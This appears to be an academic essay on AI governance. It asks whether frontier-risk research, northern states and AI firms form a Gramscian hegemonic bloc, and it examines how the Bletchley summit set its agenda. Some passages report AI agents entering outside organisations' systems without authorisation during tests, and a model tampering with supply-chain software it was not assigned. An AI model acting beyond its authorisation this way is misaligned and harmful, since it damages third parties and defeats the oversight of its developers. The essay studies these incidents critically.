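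Hobson and Corry doubted that the transfer was so simple. As a political category, "humanity" long excluded people whom others classed with nature as savages. Today it can hide that some people produce extreme risks while others are more exposed to them. Guarding against risks also has no obvious stopping point, because a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later, whereas a threat is direct and close. They cite an argument by Bostrom that they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet. The habits of national security, including its division of the world into "us" and "them", might also survive the move to a global scale, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

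That phrase is close to the hegemony thesis, but Hobson and Corry presented it as a danger and allowed that existential security might produce collective measures the world needs. They wrote in August 2023, before the first summit, and hardly mentioned AI. Britain has since moved in the direction they expected by changing "safety" to "security" in the name of its testing institute, but the summits' voluntary promises fall far short of emergency rule in humanity's name.

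Hobson was then working at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the kind of northern university centre that the second premise describes. His article fits Cox's remark that sophisticated theorists reflect on their own starting point. It also shows that where researchers work is a poor guide to what they will argue.

Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute in New York, complain more directly that the standard idea of existential risk is centred on the North. Writers on the subject usually imagine a single event that strikes everyone, such as an asteroid or a hostile superintelligence. Singh and Vale reply that the damage any hazard does depends on how exposed and how vulnerable people are, and that colonial history has left southern populations more vulnerable. They list hazards that AI already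 creates or worsens there: autonomous weapons, which northern militaries mostly use against southern populations; the automation of outsourced work; and mining and electronic waste. Bostrom counted as existential a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed way. Singh and Vale think this category should include a world that avoided a dangerous superintelligence but left the South with ecological collapse and misery.

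Singh and Vale's point about vulnerability is persuasive, and it gives southern governments a reason to care about frontier risk too. A cyberattack that hospitals in one country recover from in a week could do lasting damage in a country with fewer engineers and no spare equipment. Their claim that present hazards are as large as the predicted catastrophes is much weaker. For example, they cite a 2021 press report that call centre companies used bots almost 25 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent before the Covid pandemic. This is evidence that people were likely to lose work, but it would take several more steps to show a threat to their survival. Singh and Vale also change the meaning of "existential" from the survival of the species to the survival of particular populations. Their meaning may be more useful, but anyone who uses it is measuring something different from Bostrom.

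### What the research takes as given

The most systematic evidence for the third premise comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that linked AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

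They asked how the papers defined AI and risk, how they treated time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions they discussed. Many of the papers compared machines with humans and defined general intelligence loosely. Numerical forecasts were very common, and one philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discussed material or economic conditions. The papers generally presented AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow, and hardly mentioned chips, data centres, investment or ownership. Two of the exceptions came from critics. Thorstad questioned whether hardware and research productivity could sustain the growth that such scenarios require, and Leggett compared runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for a return on capital.

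This is good evidence that a particular academic literature leaves out ownership, but weaker evidence about frontier-risk research as a whole, much of which appears in preprints, company documents and institute reports that the two databases would miss. The search terms favour extinction and loss of control, so work on misuse is probably under-represented. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every publication and suspect that critical authors publish elsewhere.

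Ignoring an arrangement is also different from endorsing it. An engineer who writes about corrosion in bridges rarely mentions who owns the bridge, and nobody concludes that the engineer favours the owner. Cox would answer that the omission starts to matter when a whole field shares it, because readers then encounter the ownership of AI only as a background fact. That seems right, but it is a claim about the field's cumulative effect, which counting omissions cannot establish.

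The premise is also wrong about pace for part of the field. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in training AI systems. Others have gone further, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established American organisation concerned with extinction. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a MIRI text with a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and a text from DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. In its text, MIRI does not take the present order as given. It wants an international response that would either halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and it accuses the laboratories of failing to take the problem seriously. It also warns that whichever governments, militaries or laboratories controlled a superintelligence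 would gain immense power, at least for a while.

A follower of Cox could answer that a pause leaves ownership alone, since the same firms would resume work when it ended. That is a fair answer to the open letter but a poor one to a lasting international ban, which would destroy much of those firms' value. A better reply draws on Cox's insistence on feasible alternatives. He would have asked which social forces could bring about a halt, and a proposal that doesn't identify them might be radical without being critical theory in his sense. Still, the premise holds only in a weaker form, since much academic work on catastrophic AI takes ownership for granted but a vocal part of the field opposes the pace of development.

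### Does it follow that the research serves the firms?

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, suggest that companies might benefit from discussing extinction because it doesn't threaten their current business. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and would no longer matter if it caused human extinction. Safety research also makes companies look responsible while they avoid answering for more immediate harms.

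The mechanism works only as long as nobody acts on the risk, since action can bring substantial costs. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, had asked governments to treat extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. It later helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues report that the bill would have made safety tests mandatory and exposed large AI companies to legal liability. A company worried about lawsuits had little reason to welcome the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

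Technology investors also disagree about talk of catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev read Andreessen's manifesto as presenting regulators and sceptics as obstacles to progress, and precaution as part of a culture of stagnation and fear. This creates a difficulty for Bareis and colleagues, who argue that the ties of Andreessen and his fellow investor Peter Thiel to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. An investor who treats the subject as an obstacle is unlikely to promote it. If the research serves those who gain from the present order, some of them do not recognise that it does.

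The argument also has a logical gap, because research that helps the firms may help everyone else too. To show that frontier-risk research mainly serves the leading firms, a critic would need cases where the firms' interests diverged from the public's and researchers chose their questions to suit the firms. One example would be a serious danger that companies did not want studied and that researchers then avoided. Neither the review of 81 papers nor the AlgorithmWatch paper identifies such a case.

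The cruder version of the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from. If a study shows that a model can help make a pathogen, the model has the same abilities whether a northern philanthropist or Kenya's government paid for the study. Cox does not commit this fallacy, because he never inferred that a theory is false if it serves someone's interests. A critic who follows him closely can accept every finding in the field and still ask why researchers looked for those findings first.

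A claim's origins are relevant to its truth when the evidence for it is somebody's judgement. Müller and Spielkamp point out that probabilities for human-level AI come from polling experts about something without precedent. There are no observed frequencies from which to calculate them. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the experts have at stake, just as a patient might ask whether a doctor takes money from a drug company. A stake in the outcome justifies more scrutiny, but it doesn't reveal the direction of any error. An AI company's employee might exaggerate the power of its models to impress investors or play down their dangers to keep regulators away.

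### Whom critical theory is for

Cox's sentence applies to critical theorists too, as he knew. A theory can evidently condemn an order and still help make it look permanent. In the same article, Cox reported a complaint about Immanuel Wallerstein's world-systems theory, a radical account of how rich countries exploit poor ones. Critics had found that it had an unintended bias towards preserving the system, because it explained how the system keeps its balance better than how it might change.

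Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that some critical scholars regard AI's harms as so deeply rooted in society that regulation is futile. A government that accepted this view would not regulate AI companies, which is what Andreessen wants.

The critics are also mostly northern. Singh and Vale were doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden when they wrote about the Global South. Bareis and his colleagues work in Switzerland and Germany, and the German research ministry funded their review. If the second premise discredits frontier-risk research, it also discredits the critics' work.

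Within international relations, the charge is older than the debate about AI. Hobson and Sajed (2017), in *Navigating beyond the Eurofetishist Frontier of Critical IR Theory*, argue that critical theorists attack the West while crediting it with nearly all the power to act. (This is John Hobson, not Tom Hobson of the Cambridge centre.) *Is critical theory always for the White West and for Western imperialism?* (2010) adapts Cox's sentence to ask whether critical theory itself reinforces the idea of western superiority. Neither work is about AI, but the same objection applies to the hegemony thesis if it describes northern states and firms as designing the summits and southern governments as merely consenting. India gave the New Delhi summit an agenda of access, skills and energy, and describing this only as consent leaves out India's role in shaping the summit.

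That critics also write from a standpoint does not refute Cox, who would have expected it. A critic can admit to a standpoint and still be right, as can a safety researcher. But if "theory is always for someone" applies equally to both sides, it cannot show which is right, and that judgment has to rest on evidence about AI and the firms that build it.

### The incidents of 2026

Some of that evidence arrived in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered outside organisations' real computer systems without authorisation during security tests. Bareis and colleagues, whose search had ended almost two years earlier, had concluded that AI existential risks were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures deserving priority. The break-ins show that agents can act beyond their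 authorisation against real targets and that leading developers may fail to prevent it, which makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as speculation. They don't show that extinction is likely, and they can be explained without a conscious or superintelligent machine.

Critics can answer that the incidents are evidence against the firms, which built the agents, decided how fast to develop them and ran the tests that went wrong. Before the disclosures, Müller and Spielkamp had argued that highly capable models urgently needed governance and that the accountability of companies should come first. On their approach, lawmakers don't need a theory of superintelligence to deal with a break-in by a company's agent, because the break-in raises ordinary questions about who is liable, who may inspect the company and what it owes to those it harmed.

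This is a convincing account of responsibility, and frontier-risk researchers have no reason to resist it. But critics who blame the firms for losing control of their agents accept that control is a real problem, so research on it can hardly be a mere distraction, whoever paid for it. The research would also still be needed if ownership changed. A public laboratory in Nairobi or Brasília that trained similar agents would have to learn how to contain them, and would probably start with what northern firms and institutes had published.

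## Historic bloc: whether northern states, frontier firms and safety experts form one

Much of the published work on containing AI agents comes from a small group of northern firms, institutes and universities, and people move easily between them. Supporters of the hegemony thesis see these ties as a historic bloc. But Gramsci used the term for something much stronger than personal connections and occasional shared goals.

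### What makes an alliance a bloc

Gramsci left no checklist. The following four conditions are a reconstruction from his account and Cox's.

1. Material interdependence: each group needs resources that the others control, and would lose heavily by leaving.
2. Shared institutions: the groups work through standing bodies that outlast any single bargain.
3. A common outlook: they understand the problem in the same way, even where their immediate interests differ.
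4. Leadership: one group sets the direction, and makes concessions so that the others go on accepting it.

A bloc also has to last, so Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 is a useful test. An alliance that depended on President Biden's officials should have ended when they left.

Looser arrangements can look like a historic bloc from outside. A lobby asks officials for particular decisions, which they can grant without sharing its worldview. In a coalition of convenience, the members want the same decision for different reasons and separate once they have it, as when gas companies and environmentalists both campaign to close coal plants. An epistemic community, in the political scientist Peter Haas's standard 1992 definition, is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. It can advise governments without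 corporate backing, and its members may live in rival states.

Safety researchers could therefore be influential and close-knit without belonging to a bloc. To show that they belong to one, a critic needs evidence of what ties them to firms and governments, and of what happens when those ties are strained.

### Money

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the field's dominant donor, gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a compilation of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 by a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, lists both grants. The grants it itemises total about $764 million. Those for governance work rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

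Some philanthropic money goes directly into policymaking. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that nonprofits close to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has supplied much of the field's money. Metcalf worried that such spending leaves less room for other views of AI.

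These grants gave the field a presence in Washington, but they tie it to donors more than to firms. In the OpenAI grant, a safety donor funded the laboratory, which was then a nonprofit. Since about 2023 governments have overtaken philanthropists as funders. Britain's testing institute supplied $159 million and ARIA, a British public research agency, supplied $74 million, together about 30 per cent of the listed total.

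The compilation is one person's work and covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones. It counts only grants, so it leaves out what firms spend on their own safety teams. This is its most serious gap for the question of a bloc, because a company would most likely bind researchers to itself through salaries, shares and computing power. An article in AI Frontiers argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and calls for humanists to take the lead instead. So even some people who want to stop the companies see this part of the safety world as compromised.

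Governments and firms depend on one another. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes states that seek control over AI but have to work through private infrastructure to get it. It quotes a French government commission's admission that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched". In 2022, US federal agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI. Firms need public contracts and export permission, and US controls on advanced chips limit where they can sell.

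The dependence is concentrated in very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which borrows governance models from nuclear energy, observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while export-controlled nuclear-related goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers. International governance could therefore focus on five to ten companies. The paper proposes, among other options, an American-led partnership of allied governments and firms. Such a partnership would come close to a formal bloc, but in July 2025 it was only a proposal.

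The firms' backers also behave as if they need to win politicians over. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opposition to data centres has helped make AI a political issue, and AI's financiers are spending more on political activity in response.

### People

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Much of this growth came from organised recruitment and training, including by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. The field is small and young, so it has few employers and its members meet repeatedly.

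Several people have moved between firms and governments. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

Moves like these make it easier for firms to explain their views to officials, and the prospect of a later job might make an official more sympathetic. A few prominent examples can't show how common either effect is. Governments also have few other sources of people who know how to test the largest models. Critics of the industry have also worked in government. Sarah Myers West advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI before becoming managing director of the AI Now Institute. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers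 West argues that a handful of firms control the data, labour and cloud computing behind AI and have set the direction of its development.

### The community that Ahmed and colleagues found

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University, is the fullest account of how safety researchers hold together as a group. The team began the study in spring 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed explains in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) that they first identified the research, fellowships, community groups and institutions that donors were paying for, then described what that money produced. They also traced the ideas behind the field through the founding texts on existential risk.

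The team found four activities that reinforce one another. Web forums and careers advisers bring people in and direct them to jobs, including some at the laboratories. Forecasters predict when models will reach certain levels of ability, and if a model reaches one sooner than predicted, that becomes a reason to spend more on safety. Researchers work on problems such as aligning a system with human values. Prize competitions, some offering up to $1 million in total, bring these problems into mainstream computer science conferences.

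Many newcomers do not share the philosophy of the field's founders, but they pass through institutions shaped by that philosophy. Ahmed gave Hendrix the example of computer science professors who used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to take a semester off teaching. They saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The Princeton team concluded that these overlapping groups form a single epistemic community, which will continue to be heard because its members are spread across industry, universities and policy organisations.

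This is good evidence for an epistemic community, with two reservations. The Princeton team began with what donors funded, which was bound to find people with donors in common. They also chose not to examine in depth the rival community of "AI ethics" researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether safety researchers are unusually close-knit or typical of small academic fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports the team on one point, describing researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities.

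Ahmed's 2023 essay moves from describing a community to describing a bloc. She argues that safety ideas fit neatly into American strategy because leading figures in the field had long wanted Washington to monitor computing power like a wartime resource. President Biden's 2023 executive order then drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, in its provisions on the largest models. Safety ideas did fit the strategy, but that doesn't show whether the experts led the officials or the officials led the experts. Officials who already wanted to keep advanced chips from China may have found another argument for doing so in the safety literature.

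### Testing agreements

In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the sixteen companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul. The agreements gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In September 2025, after Trump had taken office and the institute had been renamed, both companies said they were still working with it and with its British counterpart. This is the best evidence that the alliance has institutions that can survive a change of government.

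The British institute has published unflattering test results even though it relies on companies for voluntary access and so has a reason not to offend them. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship model before release, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, the model tampered with software that others depend on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. OpenAI presumably cooperated in the test and so accepted some risk of embarrassment. A neo-Gramscian could call this a concession that makes the whole arrangement credible, but a public body doing its job would also be expected to publish such results.

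Membership of the wider institutions is unequal. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, notes that the rich democracies of the G7 take part in all the main efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries take part in none. But it suggests that the more important division may be between public authorities and private companies, which would put northern governments and frontier firms on opposite sides.

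### Ideas

The term "frontier" came from experts in universities, think tanks and industry working together. By their own account in Lawfare, they introduced it in a white paper in July 2023, four months before Bletchley, for highly capable models that could seriously threaten public safety. Governments then adopted similar language, which made it easier for researchers, companies and ministers to talk to each other. However, De, Lima and Zou (2026), who studied how AI companies present safety, treat it as a strategic discourse through which well-resourced actors influence the public and regulators. A company can use the vocabulary this way without sharing the researchers' fears.

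The definition of AI safety can also determine which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is AI safety research. Much of the field uses the term more narrowly, mainly for work on catastrophes from future systems. On that usage, someone who has studied biased hiring software for a decade is not a safety expert, so a minister who convenes "the safety experts" will not hear from them.

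Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, doubt that governments' conduct matches their stated ideas. In 2023, governments described frontier AI as a turning point for humankind, but responded with voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and institutes with few powers. Leslie and colleagues consider testing before release less important than who decides what the industry builds, who controls the means of producing it and who benefits. They would make AI a global public utility under democratic control. The gap between governments' words and actions could exist because firms led governments to settle for little, or because governments and firms agreed on so little that nothing stronger was possible. The second explanation would count against a historic bloc.

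Scott (2026) argues that rival camps in the AI industry share basic assumptions. One camp promotes open models that anyone can adapt, while another wants government-backed management of frontier AI. Both take for granted that development will continue, that public institutions will pay for and adopt AI, and that ownership will stay private, so in Scott's account their unity requires no secret agreement. The argument is Gramscian because it concerns assumptions that rivals never think to dispute. But the governments of China and India also expect AI development to continue and want to use the results, so those two assumptions cannot identify a specifically northern bloc.

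### Are the experts organic intellectuals?

Gramsci distinguished organic intellectuals, who emerge with the social group they speak for, from traditional intellectuals, such as scholars and clergy, who see themselves as independent of any class. In his account, a group that wants to lead society produces its own intellectuals and tries to win over the traditional ones.

Gilman applies the term "organic intellectuals" to figures such as the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who mostly regard the state as an obstacle. None of his examples is a safety researcher. If his examples are the right ones, technology capitalists take much of their understanding of themselves from people who have little patience with safety institutes. Academic safety researchers would then fit the hegemony thesis better as traditional intellectuals whom the firms have won over.

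Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of a set of beliefs about superintelligence and humanity's long-term future, and that the profit motive explains at most half of what they do. Two of DeepMind's founders held these beliefs before Google put money into the company. This would make the experts more than hired advocates, since some of the firms exist because of their ideas. It also makes it harder to say that the ideas express the interests of a class, because they predate that class's involvement.

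The same ideas have produced opponents of the firms. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article also discusses a violent attack, which PauseAI condemned, and traces the motive to the same "doomer" writings that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. He and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, later supported California's SB 1047, which OpenAI and Google opposed. A supporter of the thesis might answer that independent critics lend the summits more authority than employees could. That is true, but by that reasoning every expert would be useful to the bloc. The claim becomes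 testable only if supporters name a position that would put an expert outside the bloc. Opposing the firms on legal liability seems a reasonable candidate.

Resignations are mixed evidence for a historic bloc. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman systems, left in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had lost out to products, but within weeks he had joined Anthropic, another frontier firm. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because he gave up a lot of money by leaving and so was not simply following his employer's interests. NDTV reported that he warned that AI could kill everyone, and that he left before his shares in the company had vested.

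Employees have occasionally changed a company's policy. In 2018 Google staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and in 2022 workers at Google and Amazon called for their companies to end a contract with Israel. Reis thinks such resistance has weakened as companies have moved closer to the military. Although these disputes were about war rather than frontier risk, they show that a firm's technical experts do not automatically accept its partnership with the state.

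Chinese scientists are the most awkward case for the idea of a northern bloc. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote a paper with Bengio and Hinton warning of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Ahmed mentions a joint Chinese and American proposal from the same period that companies should spend up to 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety. According to the blurb for a later interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, much of the field is rooted in American hostility to China. That may describe how AI safety is promoted in Washington, but it doesn't explain why scientists in Beijing reached a similar view. These scientists fit easily into an epistemic community, but a northern bloc could include them only if membership didn't depend on being from the North.

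### The accord and the investigation

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

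The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

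The accord shows that fierce competitors can accept a common arrangement with the American government, and that the government was content to let them police themselves. This supports the idea of an alliance between one state and its largest AI firms. It provides little evidence about a northern bloc, because no other government signed. Signing also doesn't test cohesion much, because the signatories give up so little.

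The investigation shows that part of the same government is willing to treat the firms as possible wrongdoers. Marxists can plausibly reply that a state may discipline individual companies to protect the industry as a whole. A fine that restored public confidence in AI might benefit every laboratory, including the one that paid it. But if the accord counts as evidence of unity and the investigation as evidence of discipline, no evidence could count against the existence of a bloc. The outcome of the case will be more informative than its opening. An order that stopped the companies from deciding when to release models would affect a vital interest, whereas a settlement that repeated the accord's promises would not. For now, the two events fit Srivastava and Bullock's expectation that states and technology companies will cooperate and fight at the same time.

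### Which conditions the evidence meets

Material interdependence between the American government and the leading firms is well established. Other northern governments need the firms much more than the firms need them, as the French commission conceded. Safety researchers are in a similar position, since they depend on companies for models and computing power. Companies compete to hire them but can employ them without taking their advice.

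The testing agreements and the network of institutes partly meet the condition of shared institutions. They survived the change of government in Washington, which a coalition of convenience might not have. But participation remains voluntary, the network includes a southern state, Kenya, and its two most important members, the United States and the United Kingdom, declined to sign the Paris summit's statement.

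The safety community has a common outlook, which some company founders share, but it does not extend across northern states, frontier firms and safety experts. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in his first days back in office. Some investors, researchers and company heads consider extinction a serious possibility, while others think the subject is an excuse for regulation. Governments that nobody would place in the bloc also hold the views that these groups do share, chiefly that AI will keep developing.

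The evidence for leadership is strongest in the relationship between firms and safety experts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power over four years, and it disbanded the team ten months later. This shows the company's power over the experts, but leadership in Gramsci's sense also requires concessions that keep partners willing, and Leike resigned. It is unclear whether firms or the American state leads, since the US government both signs accords with the companies and investigates them. Overall, the evidence meets the condition of material interdependence, though unevenly, and partly meets that of shared institutions, but it does not establish a common outlook or a single leading group.

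## Agenda-setting: how frontier risk became the subject of the summits

A group can lead others without forming a historic bloc by deciding what they discuss. In 2023 the British government chose frontier risk as the subject of the first AI summit, and governments including those of the United States and China attended. Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, frontier risk was a minor item. The hegemony thesis has to explain both how the subject got onto the agenda and why it lost prominence.

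### Three levels of power

The simplest form of power is winning a disputed decision. Around 1960, Robert Dahl and other researchers studying American city politics looked for powerful people by checking who got their way in contested decisions. Their method reveals little about the AI summits, because governments negotiate in private and publish a text that all the signatories accept.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two American political scientists, objected that a group can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. They called this "nondecision-making". Those who practise it confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, a chair may leave an item off the agenda, or a campaign group may drop a demand because it expects nobody to take it up. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added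 a deeper form of power, in which shaping what people want keeps them from ever forming the demand.

The hegemony thesis depends on both of these less visible forms. The claim that northern states, firms and experts set the agenda is about nondecisions, and the claim that southern governments consented is about preferences, because consent here means coming to regard a northern project as their own.

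To show a nondecision, a critic needs evidence that someone asked to discuss an issue, that the organisers kept it off the agenda, and that the omission helped the organisers or their allies. It is much harder to show that governments' preferences were shaped, because a critic would have to know what those governments wanted beforehand and whether they would still want the northern agenda once the pressure stopped. A change of host offers a rough test, since the new host can write a different agenda.

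*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz's concept of nondecisions mixes covert control by somebody with a general bias in how a system works. For example, if officials refused to discuss working conditions because an AI company had asked them to, the company controlled the agenda. If they never thought of working conditions because every expert they knew studied biological weapons, the agenda was biased, and the company might benefit just as much without having done anything.

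### How Britain chose the subject

Britain announced the date and place of the summit in late August 2023 and published five objectives on 4 September: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action", a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration that safe development would let AI do good around the world. In the same week, according to the trade association techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, ministers began formal talks with the countries and companies they had invited. Britain had therefore fixed the subject before other governments had any formal say. The wording of the first objective also left delegates little room to question whether frontier risk deserved a summit.

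The UK government's public introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI much as the declaration later would. Officials said they had drawn on definitions already in use among companies and civil society groups. They limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. They wrote that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but that governments could deal with them better at home and in existing international processes, naming the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

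Britain openly said what it was leaving out, so nobody has to infer covert influence. The reason it gave is also respectable, because a two-day meeting that tries to cover everything will probably settle nothing. The weakness is that Britain left automation and discrimination largely to bodies in which some countries at Bletchley, such as Kenya and Nigeria, had no seat. CSIS lists nine countries at the summit that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. British officials cited the narrow membership of such bodies as a reason for holding a wider meeting.

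Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, gave another reason on a podcast, saying that no international forum had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, replied that plenty of well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already working on it, and that a government should support people who lack such backing. Both can be right, since Donelan was talking about governments and Marsh about private bodies. To show the imbalance of resources, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that one large philanthropic fund spends on AI advocacy. The first figure covers a whole industry's lobbying on every subject, while the second covers a single fund, and the comparison doesn't show whether the companies lobbied for more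 attention to frontier risk. Marsh also allowed that well-meaning technologists naturally find the newest systems more interesting than duller, more immediate harms, in which case the focus on frontier risk would reflect their bias rather than control of the agenda.

Britain planned for about 100 participants and said it would bring together a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion favours those who could afford to start early, and northern donors and laboratories had paid for most of the early work. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, described people who do not meet this criterion. He belonged to a state-funded group on the future of AI at three Chilean universities, in which almost half the members studied environmental questions such as data centres and mining, and none studied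 rogue machines. He had also interviewed residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, who were fighting a planned Google data centre expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought.

Lehuedé thought the focus on hypothetical catastrophes reflected the AI industry's interests and did not address the concerns of countries with harms like these. Chile nevertheless attended and backed the declaration, as did Kenya, where workers had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling disturbing material for AI companies. Their support shows that a southern government can accept an agenda that omits its citizens' complaints, but it doesn't show whether either government minded the omission.

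### The open letter

The UK government said it had consulted extensively with frontier AI companies, countries and multilateral organisations before the summit. Donelan also held a round table with civil society groups. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK each ran an official preparatory event, but no trade union or human rights group did.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International,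 Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

They objected that Britain had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, and had involved civil society only selectively. They called the summit a closed-door event that concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed to present harms, such as dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. They asked for an equal place in the discussions, and argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

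The letter provides much of the evidence Bachrach and Baratz would look for, since people voiced a grievance and the organiser kept it off the main agenda. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. But the signatories Connected by Data named are mostly based in Europe and North America, though the union federations have members worldwide. The letter is therefore better evidence of a northern government excluding northern critics than of the South's exclusion.

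The organisers did not completely exclude present harms either. CSIS groups the discussions at Bletchley under four headings: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the spread of AI through society. The last covered discrimination, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power. Delegates also concluded that existing systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, which would be surprising if existential fears had dominated the meeting. Nor did the United States, the most powerful northern state, simply follow the host's agenda. On the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, questioned its emphasis in a speech at the US embassy in London. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

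In the declaration published by the UK government, the signatories mentioned everyday harms, the digital divide and the UN's development goals. They welcomed other forums' work on present harms and "development-orientated approaches" that could help poorer countries build capacity. They attached no money or timetable to either, and reserved their programme of work for frontier risk.

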